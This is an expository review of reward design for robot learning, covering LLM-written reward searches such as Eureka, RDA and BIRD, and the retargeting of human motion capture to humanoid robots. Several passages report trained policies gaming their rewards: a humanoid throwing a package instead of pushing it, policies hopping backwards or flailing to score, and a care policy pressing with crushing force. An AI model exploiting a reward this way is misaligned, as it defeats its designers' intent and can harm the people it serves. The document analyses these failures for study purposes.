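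In a self-driving car example from Muslimani and colleagues, the reward is 10 points for arriving safely, 0 for staying parked and −50 for crashing. A risky drive with a 90% chance of arriving and a 10% chance of crashing has an average return of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50, or 4 points, so the reward ranks it above staying parked. A person would probably rank them the other way. The two rankings agree on the other five of the six pairs, so the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67.

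In this example, any crash penalty above 90 points would correct the order and raise the coefficient to 1. But every disagreement lowers the coefficient by the same amount, so a reward that reversed two almost equally good safe drives would also score 0.67, even though that mistake would hardly matter.

Calculating the coefficient takes only recordings and a formula, with no training. In tasks without a time limit, adding potential-based shaping terms doesn't change it if the attempts in each pair start under the same conditions.

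The recordings have to cover a wide range of behaviour, because a reward can match a person's judgement of every recording and still give its highest return to a movement nobody recorded. Muslimani and colleagues produced varied attempts by partly training learners on different rewards. In a small grid world, 12 recordings gave scores close to those from 1,200, but a robot with dozens of joints can move in far more ways.

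Eleven people with reinforcement learning experience tested the coefficient on a version of the 2009 task with the hungry and thirsty creature. They saw two rewards at a time and had to pick the one that better matched an expert's ranking. Without the coefficient, they chose the reward that trained the better policy 65% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. They chose it 93% of the time with the coefficient, and 95% when they also saw a plot of the rankings.

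Participants also finished sooner on average with the coefficient, in under 6 minutes instead of 11, but the difference was not statistically significant, and these times exclude the time needed to rank the recordings. In this study, the "expert" ranking came from the task's own performance measure, so inconsistent human judgements could not mislead the participants.

In a follow-up, *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) set a harder test by asking 11 practitioners to choose all eight weights for Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft that must land between two flags. This time a person had judged 148 pairs of recordings. All 11 practitioners could see the return their weights gave each recording, and six also saw the coefficient.

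Policies trained on the six participants' rewards touched the landing pad in 63% of attempts on average, compared with 20% for the other five. The standard error for the group of five was also 20 percentage points, so one person's reward must have worked nearly every time and the other four almost never. The difference between the groups was barely statistically significant (p = 0.042).

The coefficient did not save much tuning. People who saw it adjusted their weights 44 times on average, compared with 50 for the others. Muslimani and colleagues therefore also trained a reward model to maximise a smooth version of the coefficient directly. For each pair of recordings, the loss is

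$$L = 1 - \tanh(\alpha\,\Delta)$$

where Δ is the return of the recording the person preferred minus the return of the other, and α sets how sharply the loss changes. With α at 1, a model that wrongly puts the worse recording 10 points ahead has a loss of about 2, the highest possible. The cross-entropy loss used in most preference learning would be about 10 and would keep growing with the error.

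A few mistaken answers from the person therefore do less damage. But the curve is almost flat where the model is badly wrong about a pair, so the model also learns very little from that pair. In three simulated control tasks, including Lunar Lander, rewards learned this way did at least as well as those learned with cross-entropy.

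## Revising a reward, by hand or with a language model

When a check exposes a fault in a reward, the designer still has to choose a fix and train another policy to see whether it works. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* divides this cycle into five stages. The designer writes one or more candidate rewards, screens them for obvious errors, trains a policy on each, judges the policies, and picks the reward to revise next. Researchers sometimes jokingly call this process "graduate student descent", after gradient descent, the standard way to train a neural network.

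### What the loop costs

Training takes most of the machine time. If each round has K candidates, there are N rounds, and one policy takes t hours to train, the total is

$$C = K \times N \times t$$

The candidates in a round can all train at once on separate machines. But the next round can't start until they finish, so the designer waits at least N × t hours no matter how many machines are available.

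Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*, describe RDA, the system mentioned earlier that scores policies against an instruction. (This is a different team from RoboReward's.) For simulated humanoid tasks such as pushing a package, RDA trained 8 candidates in each of 5 rounds, and each training took 6 to 8 hours on an Nvidia A100 graphics card. At 7 hours each, the total is 8 × 5 × 7, or 280 hours of computing. One card would need nearly 12 days, and eight cards would need about a day and a half. (The paper gives 6 to 8 hours as the time per round, but its stated total of 240 to 360 hours makes sense only if that is roughly the time per policy.)

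A person who trains one candidate reward at a time would wait 5 to 30 days for ten revisions of the reward for Selder and colleagues' simulated arm, at 12 to 72 hours each. Ten revisions would take two and a half hours with the 15-minute humanoid training that Seo and colleagues reported.

The table gives the cost of one automated search for one task. The last three rows are averages calculated from the totals for BIRD, the benchmark that *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* introduces.

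| Search | Policies trained | Steps per policy | Computing per search |
|---|---|---|---|
| RDA, table-top arm | 20 | 50 million | 20–40 hours on an A100 |
| RDA, humanoid | 40 | 10 million | 240–360 hours on an A100 |
| BIRD, table-top arm | 40 | 1 million | about 5 hours on 8 virtual processors |
| BIRD, care robot | 40 | 20 million | about 7.5 hours on an H200 |
| BIRD, humanoid | 40 | 1 million | about 24 hours on an H200 |

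The simulator's speed matters as much as the number of candidates. BIRD's care-robot searches ran 20 times as many steps as its humanoid searches in about a third of the time, because the care-robot simulator runs entirely on the graphics card.

### How people revise rewards

People usually design rewards by trial and error. *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) cites a survey in which 92% of reinforcement learning researchers and practitioners said they designed rewards by manual trial and error, and 89% said the results were suboptimal, but it doesn't give the number of respondents. The survey comes from *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023), whose experiments show more about what goes wrong than the percentages do.

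Booth and colleagues confirmed in computational experiments that a designer can overfit a reward to one learning algorithm and its settings. They also found overfitting in a controlled study of experts designing rewards. This supports the warning about tuning by trial and error from Knox, an author of both papers. A laboratory that switches to a newer training algorithm may therefore have to tune its rewards again, which the cost of a single search doesn't include.

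The experts also tended to set rewards by judging how good each action was in each state, whereas the algorithm maximises the total reward over time. Booth and colleagues found that this habit leads to rewards that specify the wrong task.

Under the robosuite door reward, a robot that holds the handle down throughout an episode gets nearly 500 points. If the designer ended each episode as soon as the door opened, a robot that opened it at step 100 would get at most about 50. The best policy would then never open the door, even though each score would still look right on its own.

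### Designing for one environment at a time

A reward usually has to work in many settings, and a change that corrects the robot's behaviour in one can spoil it in another. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018) let the designer write a separate reward for each setting and used a computer to combine them.

The computer treats each reward as a clue to what the designer really wants. Suppose the designer chose the weights θ̃ᵢ in environment Mᵢ, and they make the robot follow the path ξᵢ. If the true weights were θ, the probability of that choice would be

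$$P(\tilde{\theta}_i \mid \theta, M_i) \propto \exp\left(\beta\, R(\xi_i; \theta)\right)$$

R is the reward that the path earns under the true weights, and β sets how reliable the designer is. If β is 1 and there are only two choices, leading to paths worth 5 and 3 points, the designer picks the better one about 88% of the time. The computer multiplies the probabilities for all the environments to find which true weights best explain all the choices, then plans with the average of the likely weights.

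Ratner and colleagues tested this with 30 people on a grid-world navigation task and 60 people on a simulated seven-joint arm. In the arm task, participants used sliders to weight the arm's distance from the obstacles, which were a table, a vase, and a person's head and torso. Designing for one environment at a time took 51.4% less time on average than finding a single reward for all of them. It also produced 69.8% less regret (the true reward lost by not following the best path) in new environments.

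In follow-up studies that varied the grid worlds, the advantage shrank to 25.7% less time and 43.6% less regret. The method worked best when each environment contained three or four of the five kinds of terrain. When every environment contained all five, participants had to balance them all at once with either method, and the two performed about equally. With three, seven or nine environments instead of five, the time saved was no longer significant, though regret was still lower.

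The participants, recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, could see the path they were supposed to produce, whereas a robotics engineer also has to decide what good behaviour looks like. The arm's planner could also show the effect of new weights without training anything. To compare possible choices, the method computes the best path for many sampled sets of weights, and a walking robot trained by reinforcement learning would need a separate policy for each sample. The study is good evidence that smaller design problems are easier for people, but using the method with the rewards described earlier would require an approximation that needs less computation.

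### How Eureka automates the loop

A language model can write a reward function as a computer program. Ma and colleagues built Eureka around this ability in 2023, using GPT-4.

Eureka first gives GPT-4 a description of the task and the simulator code that defines the robot's state and actions, but no existing reward. GPT-4 writes 16 reward programs. Some may not run, but on every task at least one of the first 16 did. Eureka trains a policy on each working program and measures the policy's success with a score supplied by the benchmark, which is the F in the reward design problem described earlier.

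Eureka then keeps the reward with the highest score and sends it back to GPT-4 with a short report, which Ma and colleagues call a reward reflection. The report lists the value of every reward term, and the benchmark's score, at intervals during training. A term that stayed flat may have had no effect, and one that grew far larger than the others may have dominated the total reward. GPT-4 uses the report to write 16 new versions of the reward. Eureka repeats this for five rounds and runs the search five times, so it tries up to 400 rewards per task. On a physical arm that needs two to four hours to train one policy, training 400 would take 800 to 1,600 hours.

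The revisions can change a number, change a formula or add a term. In an example with a hand turning an object, one revision makes the reward for rotation more demanding near the target. A second replaces the raw distance from fingertip to object with a score between 0 and 1. A third adds a penalty for spinning the object faster than 0.5 radians per second, but in the printed formula the penalty shrinks as the object spins faster, from 0.2 points just above that speed to about 0.001 at 1.5 radians per second. Eureka ranks rewards only by how well the policies score, so the search doesn't check that a term has the effect it is named for.

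Ma and colleagues tested Eureka on 29 simulated tasks with 10 kinds of robot. They report that its rewards outperformed expert-written ones on 83% of the tasks, with an average improvement of 52%. The 83% seems to include ties, because in the detailed results Eureka's rewards matched or exceeded the human ones on all 9 tasks in one group and 15 of 20 in the other, which is 24 of 29, or 83%.

The comparison gave each side an advantage. Ma and colleagues used training settings that other researchers had tuned for the human rewards. But Eureka could test hundreds of rewards against the same score that decided the final comparison, while the human rewards were fixed. The result shows that a large search with a language model can beat a published reward, but not how well an expert with the same computing budget would have done.

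In other experiments in the paper, two rounds of 16 candidates did better than one round of 32, which suggests that the search helped. When Ma and colleagues reduced the report to the benchmark's score alone, the average result on the first group of tasks fell by 28.6%. Starting Eureka from a human reward worked better than using either alone on every task they tried. They suggest that people are good at identifying which quantities matter but worse at combining them.

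Eureka can also use a person's feedback in place of a benchmark score. In one test, someone described in words how a simulated humanoid should change its running, and Eureka revised the reward accordingly. When 20 other people compared videos, a large majority preferred the resulting gait to the one from the fully automatic search, though it was a little slower. This approach requires a person to give feedback after every round, but they only need to describe what looks wrong.

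### Replacing the success score with a judge

When Lee and colleagues ran Eureka on a task where a humanoid has to push a package to its destination, the humanoid threw the package instead. A success rate counts both as successes if the package arrives. With RDA, they try to correct such behaviour by using a vision-language model to observe the policies.

RDA uses GPT-5 throughout, first to split the instruction into subtasks, such as walking to the package, standing behind it, putting both hands on it and pushing. GPT-5 then writes rewards with terms for these subtasks, and RDA trains a policy on each reward. GPT-5 looks at 20 images from each of three attempts by every policy, scores each subtask 0, 0.5 or 1, and explains what the robot did. RDA keeps the reward with the highest average score, rewords any unclear subtask, and has GPT-5 write new rewards.

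In one round, the humanoid leaned on the package with its torso and pushed it along. GPT-5 identified the weak hand contact and attributed it to the reward for moving the package outweighing the reward for touching it properly. It changed the subtask to require continuous contact with both hands, and multiplied the reward for forward motion by the lower of the two hands' contact scores, so the robot could no longer get much reward by pushing with its torso. For example, if the left hand scored 0.8 and the right 0.1, a forward reward of 0.6 would drop to 0.06.

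Lee and colleagues compared the methods on 12 table-top tasks and 4 humanoid tasks. To measure alignment, they had a second model rate how well the videos matched the instruction. They measured success in the simulator.

| Reward | Table-top alignment | Table-top success | Humanoid alignment | Humanoid success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human, dense | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.25 | 0.08 |
| Eureka | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.47 | slightly above 0.42 |
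| RDA | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.42 |

Watching the robot helped most on the longer humanoid tasks. On the package task, RDA reached full success by the second round, but its alignment score was only 0.30. Success could no longer measure improvement after that, yet alignment rose to 0.68 by the last round, compared with 0.28 for Eureka.

The main weakness of this evidence is that GPT-4.1 rated the final videos. Another OpenAI model had helped to select the policies, and the two models may miss the same faults. Lee and colleagues report no human ratings to compare with GPT-4.1's. The scale is also unclear. They say they divided ratings from 1 to 5 by 5, which can't give a result below 0.2, yet they report 0.08 for the human reward on the package task.

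RDA also needs a success condition. The prompts give GPT-5 the simulator's code, including the test for success. For a task in which an arm plugs in a charger, that test requires the plug to be within 5 millimetres and 0.2 radians of its final position. Along with the images, the judge receives the value of each reward term, which a camera on a real robot would not provide.

### Comparing the methods under the same conditions

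Each of these papers tested its own method with its own language model, training algorithm and tasks. BIRD puts 14 published methods into one program so that researchers can change a single part at a time. It compared six of the methods on 21 simulated tasks, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 writing every reward. Five trained 40 policies per search. The sixth, CARD, revises one reward at a time and trained only four.

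REvolve, which keeps several separate populations of rewards instead of only the best reward, was the strongest method in three of the four groups of tasks. RDA did better on the humanoid tasks. Apart from REvolve, no method consistently beat another by more than the uncertainty in the results. CARD did worse than the others, but by less than the team expected from a method that used about a tenth of the simulation. Someone with a small computing budget might reasonably try four careful revisions before running 40.

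The team also tested 30 individual design choices on nine tasks by adding each to the methods it could apply to. Only four clearly helped:

- saving policies during training and judging the one with the highest return under its own reward, instead of the last one
- summarising the feedback before giving it to the language model
- ranking candidates by whether the policies completed the task
- letting the model see the last four turns of its conversation

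If none of the 30 choices had any effect, a 95% interval would still make about one of them look helpful by chance, so the four benefits might not all appear again if the study were repeated. The choices with no clear benefit included giving the model tips on reward engineering, showing it the simulator's source code, asking the video judge several times and reporting on each reward term separately. Eureka's results had made reporting on each term look important. The two studies used different models and tasks. A 2026 model may need less help than GPT-4 did, but BIRD didn't test this because it didn't vary the model.

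Later rounds brought smaller gains. The team suggests this is because the models mostly adjusted weights and seldom changed the reward's structure. With a budget of 16 candidates, Eureka did equally well on seven of ten arm tasks whether it tried all the candidates at once or revised them over several rounds. On three harder tasks, a single round did worst.

The revisions also didn't make the rewards more like those written by the benchmarks' designers. The team measured the distance between rewards in a way that ignores potential-based shaping. The distance is 0 when two rewards favour the same policies and about 0.7 when they are unrelated. On the arm tasks, most methods started at about 0.2. Over five rounds, the distance shrank significantly in 1 of 40 combinations of method and task, and grew in 10. Rewards closer to the designers' didn't produce better policies on average, so an engineer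 can't judge a generated reward by how much it resembles an expert's.

To see whether combining useful choices improves results, the team tested 24 variations of RDA on four arm tasks. The best added five choices to RDA and beat every published method except REvolve, and a version that ranked candidates with the benchmark's own reward beat REvolve too. These rankings held when the team left out the tasks it had used for development. The team also screened roughly 600 candidate rewards before training by checking that each gave an expert's movements a higher return than random movements, and none were rejected. Rewards written by current models evidently pass a test this easy, so only stricter checks will avoid any unnecessary training.

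The team chose a weaker training algorithm for the arm tasks because a stronger one solves several of them with almost any reasonable reward. Some of the effort of designing rewards therefore compensates for a weak algorithm, and better algorithms may make that effort unnecessary without any automated search for rewards.

### When people watched the policies

The small rating study mentioned earlier, by two of BIRD's authors, covered 257 video clips. The raters could not see which method had produced each clip, but they knew the study's purpose. The table compares their completion ratings with the benchmarks' scores, both on a scale from 0 to 1.

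| Tasks | Clips | Average benchmark score | Average human rating | Correlation (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-World: table-top arm | 79 | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.78 (0.60 to 0.89) |
| MuJoCo: simple moving bodies | 41 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.57 (0.38 to 0.72) |
| Assistax: care of a patient | 70 | 0.24 | 0.45 | 0.36 (0.00 to 0.76) |
| HumanoidBench: walking and crawling | 67 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.26 (0.04 to 0.47) |
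| All | 257 | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.58 (0.37 to 0.76) |

The overall averages are almost identical because errors in opposite directions cancel out. People rated the care tasks higher than the benchmark did, because the arm reached the patient and held a plausible pose, and the raters often couldn't see whether the tool was touching the right place. They rated the humanoid tasks much lower, because the benchmark rewards an upright body moving forward and the raters didn't regard the result as walking.

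Nine of the 67 humanoid policies earned more than 75% of the benchmark's reward, and the raters judged all nine unnatural. Some flailed their limbs frantically as they moved. There were only two raters, but 70 of their 73 naturalness ratings on these tasks were the lowest possible. As evidence that doesn't depend on the raters' judgement, the team also wrote two simple programs, one that made the humanoid hop while facing backwards and one that made it rock in place. Both earned rewards comparable to those of the trained policies. The problem is the benchmark's own hand-written reward, and a search that ranks candidates by this reward will favour any that exploit it.

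One care policy in the Assistax benchmark scored well on the reward for scratching a patient's itch, but at one point it pressed on the simulated arm with a force of more than 3 kilonewtons. That is about the weight of 300 kilograms and, according to the paper, would cause severe pain. The policy scored poorly on a second reward, meant to reflect a patient's preferences, so the information needed to reject it was available in the simulator but counted for too little in the ranking. A designer who foresees the danger can add a strict force limit, but dangers that nobody has thought to measure are harder to address.

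A video judge could easily have missed the force as well. On policies that did badly, Claude Opus 5, which judged the videos for RDA, was about as close to the benchmark scores as people were. On high-scoring policies, its average error almost doubled, to about 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with about 0.23 for people. Part of that gap may reflect good judgment, because a judge that marks down a humanoid for hopping backwards has a good reason to disagree with the benchmark. But if the judge has trouble telling a good policy from a very good one, the search gets less useful guidance as the policies improve.

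### What automation saves

Using a language model most clearly saves work in writing code and adjusting weights. RDA found rewards for table-top tasks in 20 to 40 hours of computing each, and on average they worked better than the simulator's hand-written ones. The cabinet-door reward that took ManiSkill's developers over a month was not among RDA's 12 tasks, and nobody recorded the working hours in that month, so we can't calculate the saving from these two figures. They still make it plausible that a search can replace weeks of an engineer's attention with a day or two of computing. The language model itself adds a modest amount of work. BIRD's searches used about 1.5 million tokens (short pieces of text, often parts of words) each.

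The designer still has to supply a simulator of the task, a description of what the robot should do, and a way to tell whether it succeeded. Lee and colleagues had to write instructions for the humanoid tasks because the benchmark had none. The BIRD team had to define its own measure of success for the care tasks, and found that some task descriptions were inaccurate and that some cameras did not capture what the judge was supposed to assess. If people had not noticed these problems, the search would have continued and returned the reward that best satisfied a faulty test.

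Such faults also matter more when the search is automated. Trying 400 rewards gives far more chances to hit a loophole than trying ten. An engineer who tries ten by hand and watches the videos can notice strange behavior, but may see only the highest-scoring result of an automated search.

### From the simulator to a physical robot

The results for Eureka, RDA and BIRD all come from simulation, where a policy can fail thousands of times without damaging a robot. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* describes DrEureka, a 2024 extension of Eureka designed to produce policies for real robots. DrEureka first runs Eureka's search with an added instruction to make the motion stable and smooth. It then varies physical properties of the simulator, such as floor friction, and finds the range of each over which the policy still succeeds. The language model uses these ranges to propose several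 ways of randomising the physics during training. The system trains policies with each proposal, and people compare the policies on the real robot.

This arrangement keeps the time-consuming part of the loop, training the policies, off the robot. Suppose, for illustration, that the last stage produced 16 policies and each took five minutes to test. The robot would be busy for 80 minutes, compared with the 800 to 1,600 hours it would need to train 400 policies itself. The engineer also no longer has to choose the ranges of friction, mass and other properties by hand, which Seo and colleagues still had to do for their humanoids.

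There is still much less evidence from hardware than from simulation. Lee and colleagues also cite the real-world experiments of LocoVLM, a 2026 system for adapting the gaits of legged robots, but BIRD's comparison under equal conditions includes no physical robot. It therefore can't show whether the method that performs best in simulation would also perform best on hardware. DrEureka's ranges can cover only properties that the simulator represents. If the simulator treats a soft fingertip as rigid, as OpenAI's hand simulator did, no choice of friction or mass will prepare the policy for the way the real fingertip deforms.

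## Recording human and animal motion and fitting it to a robot

The benchmark reward function that gave a humanoid credit for hopping backwards illustrates how hard it is to describe walking in formulas. A recording of someone walking shows the motion directly, but before a robot can use it, someone has to turn the camera data into a moving skeleton, fit the skeleton's motion to a robot with different proportions, and discard whatever the robot could not perform.

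In *Retargeting Matters*, Araújo, Ze and colleagues (2025) took a two-minute dance from LaFAN1, a small public set of studio recordings, and fitted it in several ways to the Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 motorised joints. Policies learned some of the fitted versions almost perfectly and one not at all, although every version came from the same recording.

### Recording and clean-up

At the start of a studio session, staff calibrate the cameras, the performer changes into special clothing, and someone attaches the markers. *Can OpenCap deliver valid and reliable kinematic data for motion analysis?* (2025), a review of movement measurement in sport, lists this preparation and operator training among the main limitations of marker systems. *A SWOT Analysis of Portable and Low-Cost Markerless Motion Capture Systems* (2022) lists annual maintenance contracts and staff as costs on top of the equipment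 prices given earlier.

*OpenCap* (2023) is a system that measures movement from smartphone videos. In a field study, it needed five minutes of hands-on work per person, about 25 times less than conventional motion capture, which implies about two hours per person in a laboratory. Its hardware costs $40 to $700, about 215 times less than laboratory equipment. If that ratio refers to the $700 version, the laboratory equipment costs about $150,000. These figures come from OpenCap's developers and concern clinical measurements, so a dance session could take more or less time. They also leave out performers' fees.

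The cameras record each marker only as a dot, so software has to work out which part of the body it belongs to. A technician may have to fill a gap in the data if an arm hides a marker, or correct a label if two markers pass close together.

The markers sit on the performer's clothing or skin, so the software must also estimate where the joints are. Many datasets store the result in a standard body model called SMPL, which uses one set of numbers for the performer's build and another for the pose in each frame. At 50 frames a second, a two-minute dance has 6,000 poses.

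### A long leg and a short leg

Retargeting converts those poses into poses for the robot. Suppose the dancer's leg is 90 centimetres long from hip to ankle and the robot's is 60, with the knee halfway down each. In one step, the dancer keeps one foot planted while that leg, held straight, swings from 20 degrees in front of vertical to 20 degrees behind. The hip travels 2 × 90 × sin 20°, or about 62 centimetres.

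If the software copies the dancer's joint angles, the robot's leg swings the same way, but with the foot planted, the swing moves the robot's hip only 41 centimetres. If the software also copies the path of the dancer's hips, the robot's foot has to slide forward 21 centimetres to keep up. The foot also hangs 30 centimetres above the floor, because the robot's hips are at the dancer's height. Lowering the robot's whole body brings the foot to the floor but does not stop it from sliding.

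If the software copies the dancer's foot positions, the robot's leg is too short to reach them with the hips at the dancer's height. The software could lower the hips to 50 centimetres, and the feet would then land exactly where the dancer's did. But the robot would perform the whole dance in a crouch, with its knee bent by 67 degrees when the dancer's leg was straight.

A better approach shrinks the dancer's movement first. In General Motion Retargeting (GMR), the method that Araújo and colleagues propose, the target position for body part b is

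$$p_b^{\text{target}} = k\,s_b\,(p_b - p_{\text{root}}) + k\,s_{\text{root}}\,p_{\text{root}}$$

Here p_b is the part's position in the recording and p_root is the hips' position. The user sets the scale factors s_b and s_root for the robot, and k adjusts for the performer's height. If k is 1 and positions are measured from the planted foot, the foot's own position is zero and its target is (s_root − s_b) p_root. If both factors are two-thirds, the target stays at zero and the foot doesn't slide. If the user shrinks the leg by a third but leaves the hips' path at full size, the foot slides by a third of 62 centimetres, the same 21 centimetres as before.

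A solver then searches for joint angles that bring the robot's parts as close as possible to their targets while staying within its joint limits, a calculation known as inverse kinematics. The user decides which human part corresponds to which robot part and, as in reward design, sets weights for how much each error counts. Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Pose Distance Fields for Humanoid Robots*, say that GMR needs tedious joint-by-joint tuning of these weights.

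Their remedy is a small network that estimates how far a pose is from the nearest one in a large collection of retargeted poses. The solver adds this distance to its error, which discourages odd postures. The network takes only the joint angles of a single pose, so it can't detect a floating body or a sliding foot. The team also trained it on poses from earlier retargeting programs, and although they filtered these poses, the network may still treat a common fault as normal.

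### How faults enter the training target

A policy that imitates the dance is rewarded for matching the retargeted motion at each step, so any fault in that motion becomes part of the goal. If the target foot slides while it should be carrying weight, the policy gets the most reward by dragging its own foot or hopping. If the target puts a foot below the floor or passes one leg through the other, the simulator prevents the robot from following, and the policy learns a motion that only partly matches the target. Sudden jumps in joint angle also cause trouble because they require high speeds. A change of half a radian between frames, at 50 frames per second, requires 25 radians per second, or about four full turns per second.

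Several retargeting programs correct a clip's height by moving the whole clip up or down by a single amount, which can introduce another fault. For example, the body in a dance fitted to a robot might gradually sink by 20 centimetres. If the program raises the clip until nothing is below the floor, the dance starts 20 centimetres in the air. If it corrects the average error instead, the dance starts 10 centimetres too high and ends 10 centimetres too low.

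### Changing only the retargeting

Araújo and colleagues measured the effect of such faults on 21 clips from LaFAN1, lasting from 5 seconds to just over 2 minutes. They retargeted the clips with GMR and two other open programs, PHC and ProtoMotions, and also used versions that Unitree, the robot's manufacturer, had made with an unpublished method. They trained a separate policy on each version, using the same training program and without tuning the reward. They then ran each policy 100 times in a second simulator that imitated sensor noise and communication delays.

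Across all their tests, 14 of the clips gave success rates above 98% with every retargeting method. In the second simulator, only four clips showed large differences:

| Clip | PHC | ProtoMotions | GMR | Unitree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dance 1 | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Dance 2 | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Dance 5 | 100% | 100% | 51% | 100% |
| Run, stop and go | 74% | 26% | 100% | 100% |

Dance 1 is the two-minute dance from the start of this section. PHC's versions of the first two dances put the robot below the floor, by 60 centimetres in one case. In ProtoMotions' version of the run, the legs passed through each other. GMR's version of Dance 5 had sudden jumps in waist angle over about ten seconds. The policy for PHC's version of another two-minute dance succeeded 99% of the time, so length alone was not the problem.

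The comparison may favour GMR, partly because the team designed it. GMR reads LaFAN1's files directly, but the team had to convert them to another body model for PHC and ProtoMotions, which could have added errors. The team also replaced PHC's height correction, which had left some clips floating by 30 centimetres or more. But GMR's failure on Dance 5 supports the main finding that one bad stretch of retargeted motion can ruin a policy.

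Someone also has to choose where each clip starts. With PHC's version of a turning movement, the policy succeeded in 14% of runs that started at the first frame and in all runs that started at frame 49. The robot has to reach the opening pose safely before it can follow the rest of the clip.

In *PHUMA*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test on a larger scale. They used four methods to retarget the same motions from AMASS, a collection of many older motion capture datasets, and trained one policy on each full set. One method, SINK, reshapes a model of the human body to the robot's proportions before matching poses. The team's own method, PhySINK, adds penalties for exceeding joint limits, for feet leaving the floor when they should touch it, and for feet sliding during contact.

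The table's middle columns give the percentage of frames that passed each check, measured on a separate set of motions. The last column gives the policy's success rate on held-out movements.

| Method | Pose matches the human's | Not floating | Not below the floor | Not sliding | Policy success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard inverse kinematics | 27.6% | 55.6% | 47.8% | 59.7% | 52.8% |
| GMR | 56.3% | 14.7% | 100% | 67.7% | 61.7% |
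| SINK | 94.8% | 96.4% | 14.9% | 55.4% | 76.2% |
| PhySINK | 94.8% | 99.9% | 96.8% | 89.7% | 79.5% |

SINK put the feet more than a centimetre below the floor in most frames, yet its policy did only 3.3 points worse than PhySINK's. Shallow penetration evidently does much less harm than the 60-centimetre penetration in PHC's dances. GMR adjusts the height of a whole clip at once so that its lowest point touches the floor, which prevents penetration but leaves the feet floating in other frames.

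The two studies have conflicting results on which kind of method is better. PHC, which belongs to the same family as SINK, did worse than GMR in Araújo and colleagues' tests, but SINK did much better than GMR here. The studies used different training programs and definitions of success, and each team ranked its own method first among those it made or could download. An independent comparison would help anyone choosing a retargeting program.

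### How much recorded motion exists

Lee and colleagues describe high-quality motion capture as scarce and expensive, which limits how far it can scale. That is a fair description of LaFAN1, but newer collections are much larger:

| Collection | Hours | Source |
|---|---|---|
| LaFAN1 | 2.4 | Motion capture |
| AMASS | 21 to over 40, depending on the count | Motion capture |
| PHUMA | 73 | Motion capture and video |
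| HumanTracker | about 153 | Motion capture, 24 performers |
| BONES-SEED | 288 | Motion capture, 522 performers |
| SONIC's training set | 611 | Motion capture |

HumanTracker, the collection behind the HumanScore ratings, shows how much work it takes to record motion and fit it to a robot. Liu and colleagues recorded dance teachers, fitness and tennis coaches, and full-time motion capture actors. The finished collection averages more than six hours of movement per performer, in clips of about 22 seconds. After retargeting, the team inspected the sequences and removed segments with unexplained floating, penetration or broken contacts.

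*SONIC* (Luo, Yuan and colleagues, 2025), a project at Nvidia, started with about 700 hours of human motion and kept 611 after discarding movements the robot could not perform, such as climbing stairs and sitting. The 611 hours include a mirror image of each motion, so the original recordings may total far fewer hours. A large part of the recordings is public as BONES-SEED, already fitted to the G1.

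Qi, Chen and colleagues (2026) report the largest figure in *Humanoid-GPT*, where they trained on 2 billion frames, or more than 11,000 hours at 50 frames a second. But they had multiplied the data about fivefold by speeding up and slowing down every clip, and some of the original motion came from video. Ten times as much data raised the success rate of a small network from 83.3% to 86.0%, and that of a larger one from 88.3% to 90.4%. These gains of two to three percentage points would be expensive if every extra hour of motion had to be recorded in a studio.

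Reusing recordings costs far less than making them. *SONIC-K1* (2026) retargeted 9,991 clips from BONES-SEED to the Booster K1, a smaller humanoid with 22 joints. It then trained a policy for 135 hours on one shared graphics card, compared with about 21,000 card-hours for SONIC. A team that wants a new humanoid to walk or dance no longer needs its own motion-capture studio, although it still has to retarget and check the motion.

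### Recovering motion from ordinary video

Video offers far more variety than motion capture studios do, and SLoMo used it to teach legged robots. A computer vision model estimates the pose in each frame. Its estimate of the body's overall position is often wrong, so the person appears to float or sink, and small errors from frame to frame make the joints jitter.

Lee and colleagues studied Humanoid-X, a collection of 231 hours of motion converted largely from internet videos, and judged only 69 hours of it physically feasible. Their filtering program first takes the most common foot height in each clip as the floor and shifts the motion so that this height becomes zero. It then cuts the motion into four-second pieces and discards any with excessive jitter, too little foot contact, or a centre of mass far outside the feet, as happens when someone sits on a chair that the robot doesn't have.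 Because the pieces are short, one bad moment doesn't rule out the whole video.

The team retargeted every version of the data with SINK to isolate the effect of filtering. Training on all 231 hours gave a success rate of 50.6% on held-out movements. Applying all the filters left 62 hours and raised the rate to 87.0%. Each filter alone raised it above 80%.

The final PHUMA collection combines the filtered material with motion capture and the team's own videos. On a physical G1, a policy trained on PHUMA had an average joint position error of 34 millimetres over 24 movements, compared with 41 millimetres for one trained on AMASS. The movements came from PHUMA's own test set, which may have favoured the PHUMA policy. The team didn't test a policy trained on the unfiltered Humanoid-X on the robot, because that policy fell about three times as often in simulation and might have caused damage.

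The filters probably also discard some good movements. Someone rolling across the floor or doing a handstand has little foot contact, so a check for floating bodies may remove the rare skills that make video attractive.

### When a small selection is enough

Guan, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *LIMMT*, asked whether policies need all this data. They replayed each AMASS clip in a simulator and removed those with serious physical faults. A second program summarised the rhythm and intensity of the rest. The selection began with the most energetic clip, then repeatedly added one that differed from those already chosen, with a preference for energetic movement. They trained two existing controllers, Any2Track and TWIST2, ten times on each set:

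| Training data | Any2Track success | TWIST2 success |
|---|---|---|
| All of AMASS | 94.2% | 82.5% |
| Random 3% | 83.8% | 64.9% |
| Selected 3% | 95.6% | 86.1% |
| Selected 10% | 95.9% | 86.8% |

The selected 3%, less than an hour of movement, slightly outperformed the full set, while a random 3% did far worse, so the choice of clips mattered much more than the amount. Selecting clips this way reduces the training data but still requires a large collection of recordings to choose from. The result suggests, though, that a studio could record less if it planned a varied set of energetic movements from the start.

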